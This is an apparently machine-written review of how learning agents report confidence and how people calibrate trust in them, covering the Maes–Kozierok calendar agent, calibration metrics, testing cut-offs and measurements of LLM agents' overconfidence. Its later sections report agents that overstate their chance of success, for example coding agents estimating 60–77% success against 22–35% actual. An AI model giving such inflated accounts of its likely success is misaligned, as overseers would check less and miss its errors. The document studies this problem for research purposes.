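# Trust in learning agents that report confidence and propose actions

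## Learning agents, reported confidence and calibrated trust

A learning agent is a program or robot whose behaviour changes with experience. Many propose actions, which a person can accept, test or reject, and some also report how likely the action is to succeed, as a number or a phrase. This reported confidence can help the person decide how closely to check the proposal, but only if it tracks how often the agent succeeds and the person interprets it sensibly.

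*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993), from the MIT Media Lab, describes an early and unusually complete example of such an agent, a program that manages a calendar. At first the program only records how its user answers each meeting invitation. Later it suggests whether to accept, decline or ask for another time. *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) explains that the program shows its confidence with each suggestion and, on request, the earlier meetings that resemble the new one. A user who comes to trust the suggestions can let the program answer some invitations on its own, for instance when the meeting is still some way off and the program's confidence passes a threshold the user has set.

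The confidence figure comes from a comparison with memory. The program finds the five stored invitations closest to the new one and predicts the answer that scores highest among them. It then computes

confidence = [1 − (d_same / n_same) ÷ (d_other / n_other)] × (n_total / 5)

Here d_same is the distance to the closest stored case with the predicted answer, and d_other is the distance to the closest case with a different answer. The n terms count the cases of each kind near enough to matter (n_other never exceeds 1), and n_total is their sum. Suppose the user accepted four of the five nearest invitations, the closest at distance 2, and declined the fifth, at distance 6. The confidence is 1 − (2/4)/(6/1), or 0.92. With only two near cases in memory, the last factor would fall to 2/5, lowering the confidence.

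The formula behind that 0.92 uses distances and counts of similar cases. It doesn't use how often earlier predictions at 0.92 turned out right, so nothing in it makes the number a probability, though it looks like one. The meaning of "confidence" is still ambiguous. In *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, a survey of research on trust in agents, Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022) point to two experiments that both tested the effect of "confidence", but the word meant past accuracy in one and how closely the present case resembled the training data in the other.

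### Who is learning, and how

The calendar agent copies what its own user does, stores the right answer after a mistake, and learns from invented examples. Some robots learn in much the same way. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a person who guides a robot arm through fitting one leg to a chair and expects it to manage the others. The teacher is present for all of this learning and can still misjudge it. The paper focuses mainly on this gap between what the robot has learned and what the person thinks it has learned.

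Many deployed assistants run on large language models, programs that produce text and commands from patterns learned in training. These assistants change mostly in two ways. The first is through stored memory: the assistant saves notes about earlier work and reads them back later, while the underlying model stays the same. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lists maintaining and updating memory among the things such agents now do, and describes the deployed model as "a single checkpoint", one fixed set of trained parameters. The second is through replacement, when the developer trains a new version and substitutes it for the old one. The assistant may then become better at some tasks and worse at others from one day to the next, and the user's months of experience are with a model that is no longer in use.

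The user is learning too. Maes and Kozierok counted this as an advantage of agents that start out modestly, since the user has time to form an understanding of how the agent decides. It also makes changes in the user's behavior harder to interpret. If a person accepts more suggestions in the fourth week than in the first, the agent may have improved, or the person may have learned which jobs it handles well or got used to it.

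### Trust and reliance

Reliability is how often the agent is right, or succeeds, on a given kind of task. Trust is a person's belief that the agent will do well. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire or by asking the person to estimate the agent's accuracy. Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting a proposed action or leaving the agent in control.

Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), whose terms much later work has adopted, defines trust as an attitude that matters when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. It places trust in a chain that runs from beliefs through attitudes and intentions to behaviour, with other factors also influencing behaviour along the way. An operator may trust a system and intend to use it, yet have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence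 in one's own skill can also change reliance without changing trust.

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and the agent's reliability. Trusting the agent more than its reliability warrants is overtrust, and trusting it less is undertrust. Cancro and colleagues trace the idea of calibration to Muir, who wrote in 1987 that the human supervisor "must learn to calibrate his trust". Lee and See add that trust should have resolution, so that a large change in capability produces a large change in trust, and specificity, so that it applies to a particular function at a particular time. Specificity in time is hard to achieve with a learning agent, because an accurate judgement of its reliability may be wrong two months later.

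Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that trust calibration doesn't always make sense, because it presupposes a fixed standard and someone who can tell which outputs were correct. In their example, a hiker asks an AI tool which of two paths is better. The tool correctly identifies the shorter one, but the hiker then slips in a storm on that route, which has no shelter. It is unclear whether the hiker was right to trust the tool. The objection seems strong for open-ended advice but much weaker for a calendar entry or a chair leg, where someone can see whether the action worked.

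How much people say they trust an AI can be only weakly related to how often they accept its advice. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had 298 people predict from 15 student records who would graduate and who would drop out. A simulated AI, which did not learn or report confidence, proposed an answer for each. Scores on a trust questionnaire correlated with the rate of agreement at r = 0.25, so one accounts for about 6% of the variance in the other. One reason is that people can agree with the AI without being influenced by it, and those whose own judgments resemble the AI's will agree often however much they trust it. Participants who had to answer before seeing the advice were right 67% of the time, and the AI was right 73% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, their initial answers would match the AI's in about 58% of cases.

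For similar reasons, a high acceptance rate does not by itself show overtrust. Suppose an agent is right on 95 of 100 proposed actions. One user accepts the 95 right actions and rejects the 5 wrong ones. Another accepts all 5 wrong actions and 90 of the right ones, and rejects the other 5. Both accept 95%, but the first has made no mistakes and the second has made ten. Only someone who knows which actions were wrong can tell these users apart, so Spillner and colleagues measure overreliance as the rate at which people accept incorrect advice. Even this rate is imperfect evidence of what people believe about the agent, because someone who correctly expects five failures in a hundred may decide that checking every action isn't worth the effort.

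### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration can describe the agent's reported confidence as well as a person's trust, and the two are often confused. Confidence calibration is how closely the agent's reported confidence matches its success rate at that confidence, regardless of how much anyone trusts it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard example that of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration means that P(success | confidence = p) = p for every p. If an agent marks 100 actions "90% sure" and 70 of them succeed, the gap is 20 percentage points.

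An agent usually reports many different levels of confidence, and the usual summary of all the gaps is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the n actions into M bins by reported confidence. For each bin B_m one takes the share of actions that succeeded, acc(B_m), and the average reported confidence, conf(B_m), and finds the size of the difference. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by how many actions fall in each bin:

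ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

The ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence because its formula uses only the size of each gap, not its sign. Lin and colleagues also warn that the ECE depends on the choice of bins, sometimes enough to change which method scores best.

An agent can reach an ECE of zero without distinguishing its correct actions from its incorrect ones. If it reports 70% for every action and is right 70% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but a user with time to check only some actions can't tell which to pick. For this reason, both Lin and colleagues and *CALIBER* (2026), a study of how language models state confidence before and after reasoning, argue against relying on calibration alone. Such an agent lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures. Researchers commonly measure discrimination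 with AUROC, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet. If you repeatedly drew one correct and one incorrect prediction at random and bet that the correct one had the higher confidence, AUROC is the share of bets you would win. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Three invented agents, each of which succeeds on 70 of 100 actions, show how the two properties come apart.

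| Reported confidence | ECE | AUROC | Failures found by checking the 40 least confident actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every action | 0 | 0.50 | about 12 of 30 (checks fall at random) |
| 90% on 60 actions, of which 54 succeed; 40% on the other 40, of which 16 succeed | 0 | 0.79 | 24 of 30 |
| 99% and 80% on the same two groups | 0.21 | 0.79 | 24 of 30 |

The agent in the last row is badly overconfident, but a user who ignores the size of its confidence figures and checks the lower-confidence group does as well as with the agent in the row above. If the user instead takes "80%" at face value and skips the checks, they expect 8 failures in that group but get 24.

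The early results for the calendar agent are mostly evidence that its confidence discriminates between correct and incorrect predictions. Kozierok and Maes ran seven agents through several months of simulated meetings and plotted the confidence of each prediction against time. Confidence in correct predictions began to rise, while confidence in incorrect ones stayed low. Establishing calibration would require counting successes at each level of confidence. The users were also simulated, so the plots do not measure trust.

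Calibrated confidence in each step of a task does not guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole task. Lin and colleagues prove this with a two-step agent whose success at each step depends on the same coin toss. A report of 50% is calibrated for each step, and multiplying the two gives 25% for the task. But if both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time, and if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task never succeeds. A person who approves a series of steps, each with well-calibrated confidence, may therefore still misjudge how likely the whole task is to succeed.

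### Week one and week four

Suppose that in its first week an agent reports 50% confidence on every action and succeeds on 50% of them. By week four it reports 95% and succeeds on 75%. The agent's success rate has risen by 25 points, so a user has good reason to trust it more. Trust of 75% would match the agent's reliability. Trust that follows the reported 95% is 20 points too high, and trust that stays at 50% is 25 points too low.

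Overstated confidence mainly affects testing, which means checking a proposed action, or trying the agent on known cases, before accepting the action. Suppose an agent reports 95% confidence but its actions succeed only 75% of the time. A user who believes the report expects 5 failures in the next 100 actions, but there will be about 25. A user willing to tolerate 5 failures may reasonably stop testing, and then loses the easiest way to discover that the reported confidence was too high.

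Several common summaries of this month would miss the problem. Trust correlates positively with reliability both for the user who ends at 75% and for the user who ends at 95%, because trust rose as the agent improved. If the two weeks have equal numbers of actions, the pooled ECE is 10 points, half the error that the user faces in week four. Within either week, confidence doesn't help the user choose what to check, because every action carries the same figure, yet the pooled AUROC is about 0.63, which suggests that it helps somewhat.

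### What different kinds of evidence can show

Few studies combine learning, reported confidence and proposed actions, so an account of how people behave in their fourth week with such an agent has to draw on work that omits at least one of the three. Decision theory can show when an agent should speak up or act, and when a person should test it, given the costs of errors and interruptions. Its recommendations are only as reliable as the probabilities used. Studies that compare an agent's stated confidence with outcomes can show, for example, that an agent reporting 95% confidence is right only 75% of the time. These studies don't include users, so they can't show whether anyone would believe the reported figure.

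Controlled experiments can vary stated confidence while holding reliability fixed, so that a difference in trust can be attributed to the stated confidence. How much they reveal about trust calibration depends on the measure. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 papers and found that most compared trust in a more reliable system with trust in a less reliable one. Higher trust in the better system is a good sign, though people may be overtrusting both. Some papers correlated trust with reliability instead, but the correlation can be strong even when people overreact to changes in reliability. Others calculated an ideal amount of reliance and measured departures from it. In one such experiment, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles, with credit for speed and accuracy, and could delegate images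 to an automated aid. Depending on the aid's reliability, delegating 18 images might be too many and 10 too few. This method measures the direction and size of errors in reliance, but reliance may not reflect trust, since participants may delegate just to save themselves work. The review found no field studies among the 96 papers.

Usage records from deployed agents can cover months of use with real work at stake. They can show, for example, when users turn on auto-approval, a setting that lets an agent act without asking each time. But they usually don't record what the user believed or whether an accepted action was right, and the model, the tasks and the mix of users may all change over the same period. Researchers can ask about belief and habit directly in surveys. But if questionnaire trust and actual agreement correlate at only 0.25 within a single session of about fifteen minutes,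 people's reported trust is a weak indicator of how often they check.

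## Theory of when an agent should suggest, act or be tested

An agent that has predicted a useful action can stay silent, suggest the action or carry it out. A person who receives the suggestion can reject it, test it or accept it. Both decisions depend on how likely the action is to succeed and on how much trouble errors, checks and interruptions cause. Most work on these decisions consists of designs and calculations. The agents all learn, or appear to, and all use some measure of confidence to decide what to do, though only some display it. Hardly anyone measured users' trust, so this work mainly helps to show what must be true before an agent's rising confidence justifies more trust from its users.

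### From stored cases to a suggestion

Maes and Kozierok's calendar agent stores a description of the situation for each invitation, and the user's answer. Kozierok and Maes used descriptions with 32 features, covering the meeting, any conflicting meetings and the user's schedule for that day and week. They chose the features by hand, so the agent can't take account of a reason for declining that none of them captures.

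When a new invitation arrives, the agent measures the invitation's distance from each stored case as a weighted sum of the differences between their features. The weights come from the agent's own records, so the organiser's identity gets a large weight if it has been a good predictor of the user's answers. Two organisers count as similar if the user has tended to treat their invitations the same way. The agent then takes the five closest cases and scores each possible action by adding up 1/distance over the cases in which the user took it.

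Take the earlier example of a user who accepted four of the five closest invitations and declined the fifth, at distance 6, and suppose the accepted ones were at distances 2, 3, 4 and 5. Accepting scores 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 1.28. Declining scores 1/6, or about 0.17, so the agent predicts that the user will accept. Its confidence in that prediction comes from the formula already introduced:

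[1 − (d_same / n_same) ÷ (d_other / n_other)] × (n_total / 5)

As before, this comes to 0.92. The counts include only cases nearer than 12, and the agent sets a negative result to 0.

Both papers define n_other, a term in the formula, as "the minimum of 1 or the number" of near cases with a different action. Read literally, n_other never exceeds 1. A lower limit of 1 is much more plausible, because it avoids dividing by zero when no such case is near. It also fits Fleming and Cohen's example of an email agent of the same design, in *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*. The user files messages from David Fleming under "David" and messages about a hockey pool under "Hockey", and then David Fleming writes about the hockey pool. Two of the four closest cases support each folder, at almost equal distances, and Fleming and Cohen describe the agent's confidence as very low. The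 formula gives a confidence of 0.04 with a lower limit of 1, but at least 0.39 with an upper limit of 1. The calendar example gives 0.92 under either reading.

The agent compares its confidence in an action with two thresholds. Above the suggestion threshold, which Maes and Kozierok called "tell-me", it suggests the action to the user. Above the higher action threshold, or "do-it", it acts without asking and adds the action to a report that the user can view at any time. The user sets both thresholds for each kind of action, and can require more confidence for actions that are harder to reverse. If the thresholds for accepting invitations are 0.3 and 0.95, an agent with a confidence of 0.92 suggests accepting but leaves the decision to the user.

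### How confidence can rise without more success

The formula measures how close the past cases are and how much they agree, so confidence can rise just because the agent has stored more cases. Suppose a user accepts 80% of project meetings and declines the rest for reasons that the agent's features don't capture. The agent's best strategy is to predict acceptance every time, which is right 80% of the time however many cases it stores. Early on, it might have two accepted invitations within range, the closest at distance 8, with the closest declined one at distance 16. Its confidence is [1 − (8/2) ÷ (16/1)] × (2/5), or 0.30. Months later, the closest accepted case is at distance 2, the closest declined one is at distance 4, and four of the five neighbours are acceptances. Its confidence is now [1 − (2/4) ÷ (4/1)] × (5/5), or 0.88, but it is still right only 80% of the time.

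Trust can also raise an agent's confidence. Kozierok and Maes's agent treats an accepted suggestion the same as a decision the user made unprompted, and stores it as a new example. If the user accepts a wrong suggestion without checking it, the agent has one more similar example supporting the same answer when the next such invitation arrives. Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) found a related problem in simulations of people training an agent through rewards. Trainers who could see the agent's uncertainty might give poor feedback that reduced the uncertainty without improving the agent's performance.

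Fleming and Cohen propose that agents compare their predictions with what users do and recommend changes to the thresholds based on the results. This would tie the thresholds to how well the agent predicts, which the formula alone doesn't do. The comparison works best when users decide before they see the prediction, because a user who accepts every prediction makes any agent look accurate.

### Results from the prototypes

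Maes and Kozierok published their results when tests with real users were only beginning. For the simulated tests, Kozierok and Maes invented a research group of a professor, her director and six students, gave each person a timetable and habits, and wrote a series of meeting requests with each person's answers. All seven agents eventually made mostly correct predictions and had little confidence in the wrong ones. The plots leave out each agent's first five predictions, which were essentially random.

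This is encouraging, but the invented users followed rules their inventors had written. Maes and Kozierok expected real people's inconsistencies to slow the agents' learning.

*Collaborative Interface Agents*, from the same MIT group, used real email from two graduate students, about 100 messages each over three days. With the suggestion threshold at only 0.1, a new agent needed about 40 examples before it consistently made suggestions. It made several mistakes early on and several more near the end, when a new pattern appeared in the user's behaviour. The paper describes the agent's improving performance "in terms of confidence in predictions", which is a poor measure for judging whether that confidence deserves trust.

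### The argument for gradual trust

Maes and Kozierok also preferred agents that learn because users can come to trust them gradually. They cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's argument that a sophisticated, autonomous agent would leave its user with a feeling of lost control and understanding. A learning agent has little to offer at first, so the user makes most of the decisions. As its suggestions improve, the user can compare them with their own choices, look at the past cases behind them and hand over more work. If this goes well, the user's trust grows as the agent becomes more competent.

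Maes put the point more briefly in a 1995 *Wired* interview, quoted in an Elon University collection of predictions: "Trust has to be earned, and that always takes time." But her group was also trying to shorten that time. In the email experiment, a new agent that could consult a colleague's experienced agent made accurate predictions with high confidence as soon as the user switched it on. Such an agent may deserve a lot of trust on its first day, but its user hasn't yet had the weeks of observation that were supposed to show how much trust it deserves.

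The argument for gradual trust assumes that the agent's confidence tracks its success. Otherwise the agent will pass the thresholds for work that it does badly. The simulated agents met this condition fairly well, since they made most of their errors when their confidence was low. The condition can fail, as in the case of the user whose project meetings depend on unrecorded reasons.

It also assumes that the user sees the errors, which depends on the thresholds. Below the suggestion threshold, the user sees a prediction only on request. Between the thresholds, the user has to respond to every suggestion, so they learn most about the agent here. Above the action threshold, the user can discover a mistake only through its consequences or in the report of completed actions, which they may not open. When an agent becomes confident enough to act alone, its user therefore gets less evidence about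 whether that confidence is justified.

Finally, conditions have to be stable. A user who changes jobs may start declining meetings they used to accept. For a while the five closest cases will all be old acceptances, so the agent will be highly confident and wrong. Kozierok and Maes knew that university schedules change often, and planned to let users mark parts of their recent behaviour as a poor guide to the future. Their agent also deletes its oldest cases, but only when its memory is full.

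### When to reject, test or accept

How much testing is worthwhile depends on the stakes, and a simple model gives exact cut-offs. Let p be the probability that a proposed action succeeds. A right action brings a benefit b, and a wrong one causes a loss c. Testing costs t, and for now the test is perfect, so the user carries out the action only if it is right. Rejecting the action gains and loses nothing. The expected gains are:

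- accept: pb − (1 − p)c
- test: pb − t
- reject: 0

Testing is better than rejecting when pb exceeds t, or equivalently when p is above t/b. Accepting is better than testing when the expected loss from errors, (1 − p)c, is less than the loss from testing, t, which happens when p is above 1 − t/c. The user should reject below t/b, test between t/b and 1 − t/c, and accept above 1 − t/c. If t is greater than bc/(b + c), testing is never worthwhile, and the user should accept when p is above c/(b + c).

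With b = 10, c = 40 and t = 2, the cut-offs are 20% and 95%.

| Chance of success | Gain from accepting | Gain from testing | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −35 | −1 | reject (gain 0) |
| 50% | −15 | 3 | test |
| 80% | 0 | 6 | test |
| 95% | 7.5 | 7.5 | test or accept |
| 99% | 9.5 | 7.9 | accept |

Suppose an agent reports 97% confidence but succeeds only 80% of the time. A user who believes the report expects to gain 8.5 from accepting an action and 7.7 from testing it, so accepting looks better by 0.8. At the true success rate, accepting gains 0 on average and testing gains 6.

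Undertrust can cause small or large losses. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time but the user trusts it only 90%, the user keeps testing and loses 1.6 per action. The loss from unnecessary testing is at most t, which is 2 here. But if undertrust leads the user to reject actions, the loss can be as large as from overtrust. A user who thinks the 80% agent succeeds only 15% of the time will reject its actions and again lose 6 each time.

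The upper cut-off supports Maes and Kozierok's decision to set separate thresholds for each kind of action. It depends on the cost of a test relative to the loss from an error, and not on the benefit of success. With t still at 2, the cut-off is 50% for an action with a loss of 4 and 99.5% for one with a loss of 400.

A user can't enter these percentages as thresholds in the calendar agent, because its confidence of 0.95 doesn't mean a 95% chance of success. Kozierok and Maes planned to show each user a plot of the agent's right and wrong predictions at different levels of confidence. This would help, but a few dozen predictions can't establish a high success rate. An agent that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting 20 in a row right. To rule out a success rate below 99.5% at the usual 5% significance level, a user would need about 600 successes without a failure. Personal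 experience is therefore unlikely to justify going without tests for actions where a mistake would do the most harm, so the user has to rely on other evidence or keep checking.

### Imperfect tests and repeated use

Real checks make mistakes. Let m be the share of wrong actions that a test passes, and f the share of right actions that it fails. The expected gain from testing becomes

p(1 − f)b − (1 − p)mc − t

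The user should now test when p lies between (t + mc) / [(1 − f)b + mc] and [(1 − m)c − t] / [(1 − m)c + fb]. If the test misses a quarter of wrong actions and fails a tenth of right ones, this range shrinks from 20–95% to about 63–90%. Rejecting becomes the best choice for many mediocre agents, because a wrong action may pass the test. Accepting becomes the best choice at a slightly lower p, because the test prevents fewer losses and blocks some good actions. For the agent that succeeds 80% of the time, testing still gains 3.2 on average, compared with 0 for accepting.

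Some checks are less reliable than they seem because they repeat the agent's own reasoning. For example, the calendar agent can show the user the past cases behind a suggestion. If the agent has overlooked something its features don't record, those cases will look as convincing as they would for a correct suggestion. The cases won't show what the agent missed, but they can still remind the user of it.

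The model also considers each action without regard to later ones. With an agent that someone will use for months, a test has extra value because it reveals how reliable the agent is. Suppose a user thinks there is a 90% chance that an agent succeeds 99% of the time and a 10% chance that it succeeds only 80% of the time. The average is about 97%, so the user should accept under the cut-offs for a single action. Testing the first 20 actions instead would raise the expected loss by about 17. But if the agent is the less reliable one, about four of the 20 will fail, and the user can keep testing, which lowers the expected loss by 6 on each later action. Over 1,000 further actions, a 10% chance of that reduction is worth about 600. This assumes that the user wouldn't otherwise notice the errors, which is likely when their effects appear late or somewhere else.

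The same reasoning supports occasionally testing an agent that keeps changing, even after a long run of successes. A new version of the underlying model or a new kind of task makes the old results less informative, so a few more tests become worthwhile.

### Agents that ask for help when unsure

So far the user has decided when to check the agent, but the agent can make part of that decision itself. Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, taught an agent to drive a simulated car through slower traffic by staying in its lane or moving left or right. When the agent was unsure, it stopped and asked a human teacher to show it the correct action, then added the demonstration to its data and retrained. The teacher saw no confidence figure and no proposed action, and could judge the agent's confidence only by whether it asked for help.

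The agent asks when a state is unfamiliar or ambiguous. A state is unfamiliar if its distance to the closest past demonstration is more than three times the average distance between neighbouring demonstrations. It is ambiguous if similar situations have led to different actions and the agent's confidence in its choice is low. To set a separate confidence threshold for each boundary between actions, the program trains on part of the data, tests itself on the rest and averages its confidence in the choices it got wrong.

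These thresholds are directly connected to failure, unlike the calendar agent's confidence formula. But an average is lenient, since some of the known errors will usually have confidence above it. Chernova and Veloso note that a more cautious designer could use the maximum instead.

They compared several ways of choosing demonstrations, all starting from the same 300 demonstrations. They tested each finished agent for 1,000 time steps on a fixed stretch of road. The collision rate is the share of those steps in which the car was touching another car.

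| Who chose the demonstrations | Demonstrations | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, with no information about confidence | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Agent, with one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Agent, with several calculated thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher, correcting mistakes after they happened | 547 | 0% |
| Agent's requests plus teacher's corrections | 703 | 0% |

The two agents that relied only on their own requests were still colliding when they had stopped asking for help. Typically they merged too close to another car and touched its bumper. The lack of requests therefore didn't show that they had learned the task. Because the agents were confident when they made these mistakes, more requests of the same kind couldn't have fixed the problem. The teacher had to watch and correct the agents. In the version that combined requests with corrections, the agent's requests produced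 83% of all demonstrations, but the teacher's corrections made up 73% of the last 100.

Asking was still useful. The agent had 278 collisions during training with corrections alone, and 188 when it could also ask. Corrections also demanded the teacher's constant attention, and in the corrections-only condition Chernova and Veloso slowed the simulation from five frames a second to two so that the teacher could keep up. One author did all the teaching, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other people. But the agent would make some confident errors whoever taught it, and that matters more to a user deciding when to stop checking.

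*Teaching Agents to Learn* (Maulsby and Witten, 1997) describes Turvy, a simulated agent that learned to edit a bibliography from its user's examples and spoken hints. A researcher behind a curtain played Turvy. The participants, four in a pilot and seven in the main study, knew this but mostly treated Turvy like a machine. When Turvy tried out a new rule, it described in detail what it was about to do. It showed growing confidence by saying less and working faster.

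This saves the user time if the confidence is well founded, but it also makes testing harder, because the user has less explanation to check and less time to interrupt. In the model above, raising the cost of a test from 2 to 4 lowers the cut-off for accepting from 95% to 90%. A confident manner can therefore lead a sensible user to check less, even if it doesn't change how reliable they think the agent is.

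In one session, Turvy had learned to find an author's surname by taking the word before the first comma or colon. The rule worked until Turvy reached "Kurt van Lehn" and selected only "Lehn". The user noticed and corrected it, but someone who had stopped watching after a few successful entries would have missed the error. Participants expected Turvy to save them time and said they would use a real version, but they thought leaving it unsupervised would be foolhardy. Maulsby and Witten didn't compare Turvy with a version that kept describing its actions, so we don't know how many more errors users would have caught with one.

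### Preferences and interruptions

A threshold on confidence can also select the wrong kind of help. An agent may have a very good solution to a clash between two meetings when the user only wants to know that the clash exists. Schiaffino and Amandi (2005), in *Personalizing user–agent interaction*, argue that confidence-based agents ignore which kind of help the user wants. They also object that the thresholds are fixed and the same for every action and situation. Maes and Kozierok's agent does let users set thresholds for each action, but those thresholds don't adjust to the situation, such as whether the user is busy.

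The effect of interruptions shows why they should. Suppose that each suggestion causes a loss of i by interrupting the user, and that the user will test it. Suggesting is better than staying silent when p is above (t + i)/b, and acting is better than suggesting when p is above 1 − (t + i)/c. With the earlier numbers and i = 0, the thresholds are still 20% and 95%. If the user is busy and i = 3, they become 50% and 87.5%. The agent should make fewer weak suggestions, but should also act on its own at a lower probability of success. Lowering the threshold for acting is only right if p is a real success rate. If p is an inflated confidence figure, a busy user will get more unapproved mistakes when they have the least time to notice them.

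Schiaffino and Amandi discuss an agent that makes this kind of calculation, Eric Horvitz's LookOut, which helped Microsoft Outlook users with messages and scheduling. LookOut estimated the probability of each goal the user might have, weighed the benefits and drawbacks of acting, and then waited, asked what the user wanted or went ahead. Schiaffino and Amandi object that the values for these benefits and drawbacks came from defaults or the user's settings, which don't capture how someone wants to interact with the agent in different contexts. This is a practical weakness because few people could put a figure on how disruptive an interruption would be at a given time, let alone keep that figure up to date.

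Schiaffino and Amandi (2006), in *Polite Personal Agents*, surveyed 42 people with some experience of software agents. Of these, 76% would accept an interruption only if the matter was important and relevant to them, 14% would not accept any and 10% did not mind. Their agent learns from the user's reactions whether to warn, suggest or act, and whether to interrupt. It records each situation, the help it gave, whether it interrupted and how the user responded, then looks for regularities, such as a user who asks for a suggestion whenever the agent only warns about a clash between two of their own meetings. If it has no rule for a situation, it falls back on confidence.

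Schiaffino and Amandi compared this method with a confidence-based one on 39 sets of calendar interactions, which they built from interviews with 12 users about their preferences. Help counted as correct if it was the kind that the user's profile called for. On average, their method was correct 70% of the time and the confidence-based method 60%. Much of the difference came from frequent problems where the user wanted only a warning, but the confidence-based agent offered a solution or acted. Some of its disadvantage may therefore come from not being able to give warnings, which a designer could fix without learning anyone's preferences. In their 2005 paper, an earlier version of the method also did better in a test with 30 users of a calendar system, half of whom had an agent without it.

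The comparisons measured whether the agent gave the kind of help users wanted, but not whether its suggestions were right or whether users accepted wrong ones. Those questions matter because a user who overtrusts the agent may tell it to stop asking. If the agent learns that preference and complies, the user will have fewer chances to discover that it is less reliable than they believed.

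## Measurements of whether agents' reported confidence matches their success

The cut-offs for accepting or testing an action work only if the agent's reported confidence is close to its real success rate. Researchers check this in agents built on language models by collecting their confidence figures, letting them finish, and comparing the figures with how often they succeed. Most of these studies test agents that use tools or take actions, but few test agents that learn. None includes users, so the studies can't show how people would interpret the figures.

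### Ways to obtain a confidence figure

The simplest method is to ask the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. This works with any model and produces the kind of figure a user might see.

Another method uses token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) combines the probabilities ℓ of an answer's m tokens into a geometric mean:

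confidence = exp[(1/m) × Σ ln ℓ_i]

A model's confidence in an answer can be measured as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.71. This figure depends on how predictable the wording was, so it can be low just because the probability is split between two phrasings of the same correct answer. Many commercial models also don't provide full access to these probabilities.

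The third method is to repeat the task and measure agreement. If six of eight runs give the same answer, the confidence is 0.75. This multiplies the computation needed, gives no figure until the runs have finished, and assigns high confidence to an agent that makes the same mistake every time.

Researchers then mark each task as a success or failure, using hidden software tests, an answer key or another language model as judge. Besides expected calibration error and AUROC, they often use the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. For an agent that succeeds on 35% of tasks, reporting 35% every time scores 0.23 and reporting 73% every time scores 0.37. Because an agent gets the best expected score by reporting its true chance of success, the Brier score is also useful as a training reward.

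*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers have mostly tested methods of measuring uncertainty on single-step questions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, compared these methods on long research tasks, using five models whose token probabilities are available. Confidence stated at the end of the task had a mean AUROC of 0.85 and beat measures based on token probabilities in all 15 combinations of model and question set. It also beat most measures of agreement in the two models on which the team tested those measures. But Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, found that the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller and older model, predicted success barely better than chance and less accurately than a measure based on its token probabilities.

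Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can use them to train a separate predictor of the agent's success. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), such predictors beat those based on token probabilities in all nine combinations of model and environment. Activation-based predictors may help developers more than users, who usually see only what the agent reports.

### Predictions before, during and after a task

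In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues collected estimates of an agent's probability of success on 100 difficult programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro collection. They asked for estimates before the work began, at three points during it, and after the agent had produced a solution. The same model did the work and made the estimates, though the final estimate came from a fresh copy that reviewed the solution but could not run tests.

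| Model | Actual success | Estimate at 25% of steps | At 50% | At 75% | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Each row covers the same 100 tasks, so the share that eventually succeeds is the same in every row. For Claude that share is 27%, so calibrated estimates would average 27% at every stage. Estimates would rise on tasks that were going well and fall on the others, but these changes would cancel out. Any large change in the average means that the estimates were wrong at some stage.

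Confidence fell during the work by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the fall did little to distinguish them. At the 75% mark, AUROC was 0.53 for GPT, 0.52 for Claude and 0.64 for Gemini. Seeing the finished solution didn't clearly improve the estimates either. AUROC was 0.51 to 0.58 after completion and 0.53 to 0.64 before the work started, although with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer.

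Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, this only lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions alike. A standard statistical correction of its original estimates reduced the error much further, to 0.01, but did not make GPT any better at telling good solutions from bad ones. Because the AUROC was only 0.58, the corrected estimates must mostly have stayed close to 35%. A user could learn from them that GPT's work needs checking, but they wouldn't help much in choosing which solutions to check.

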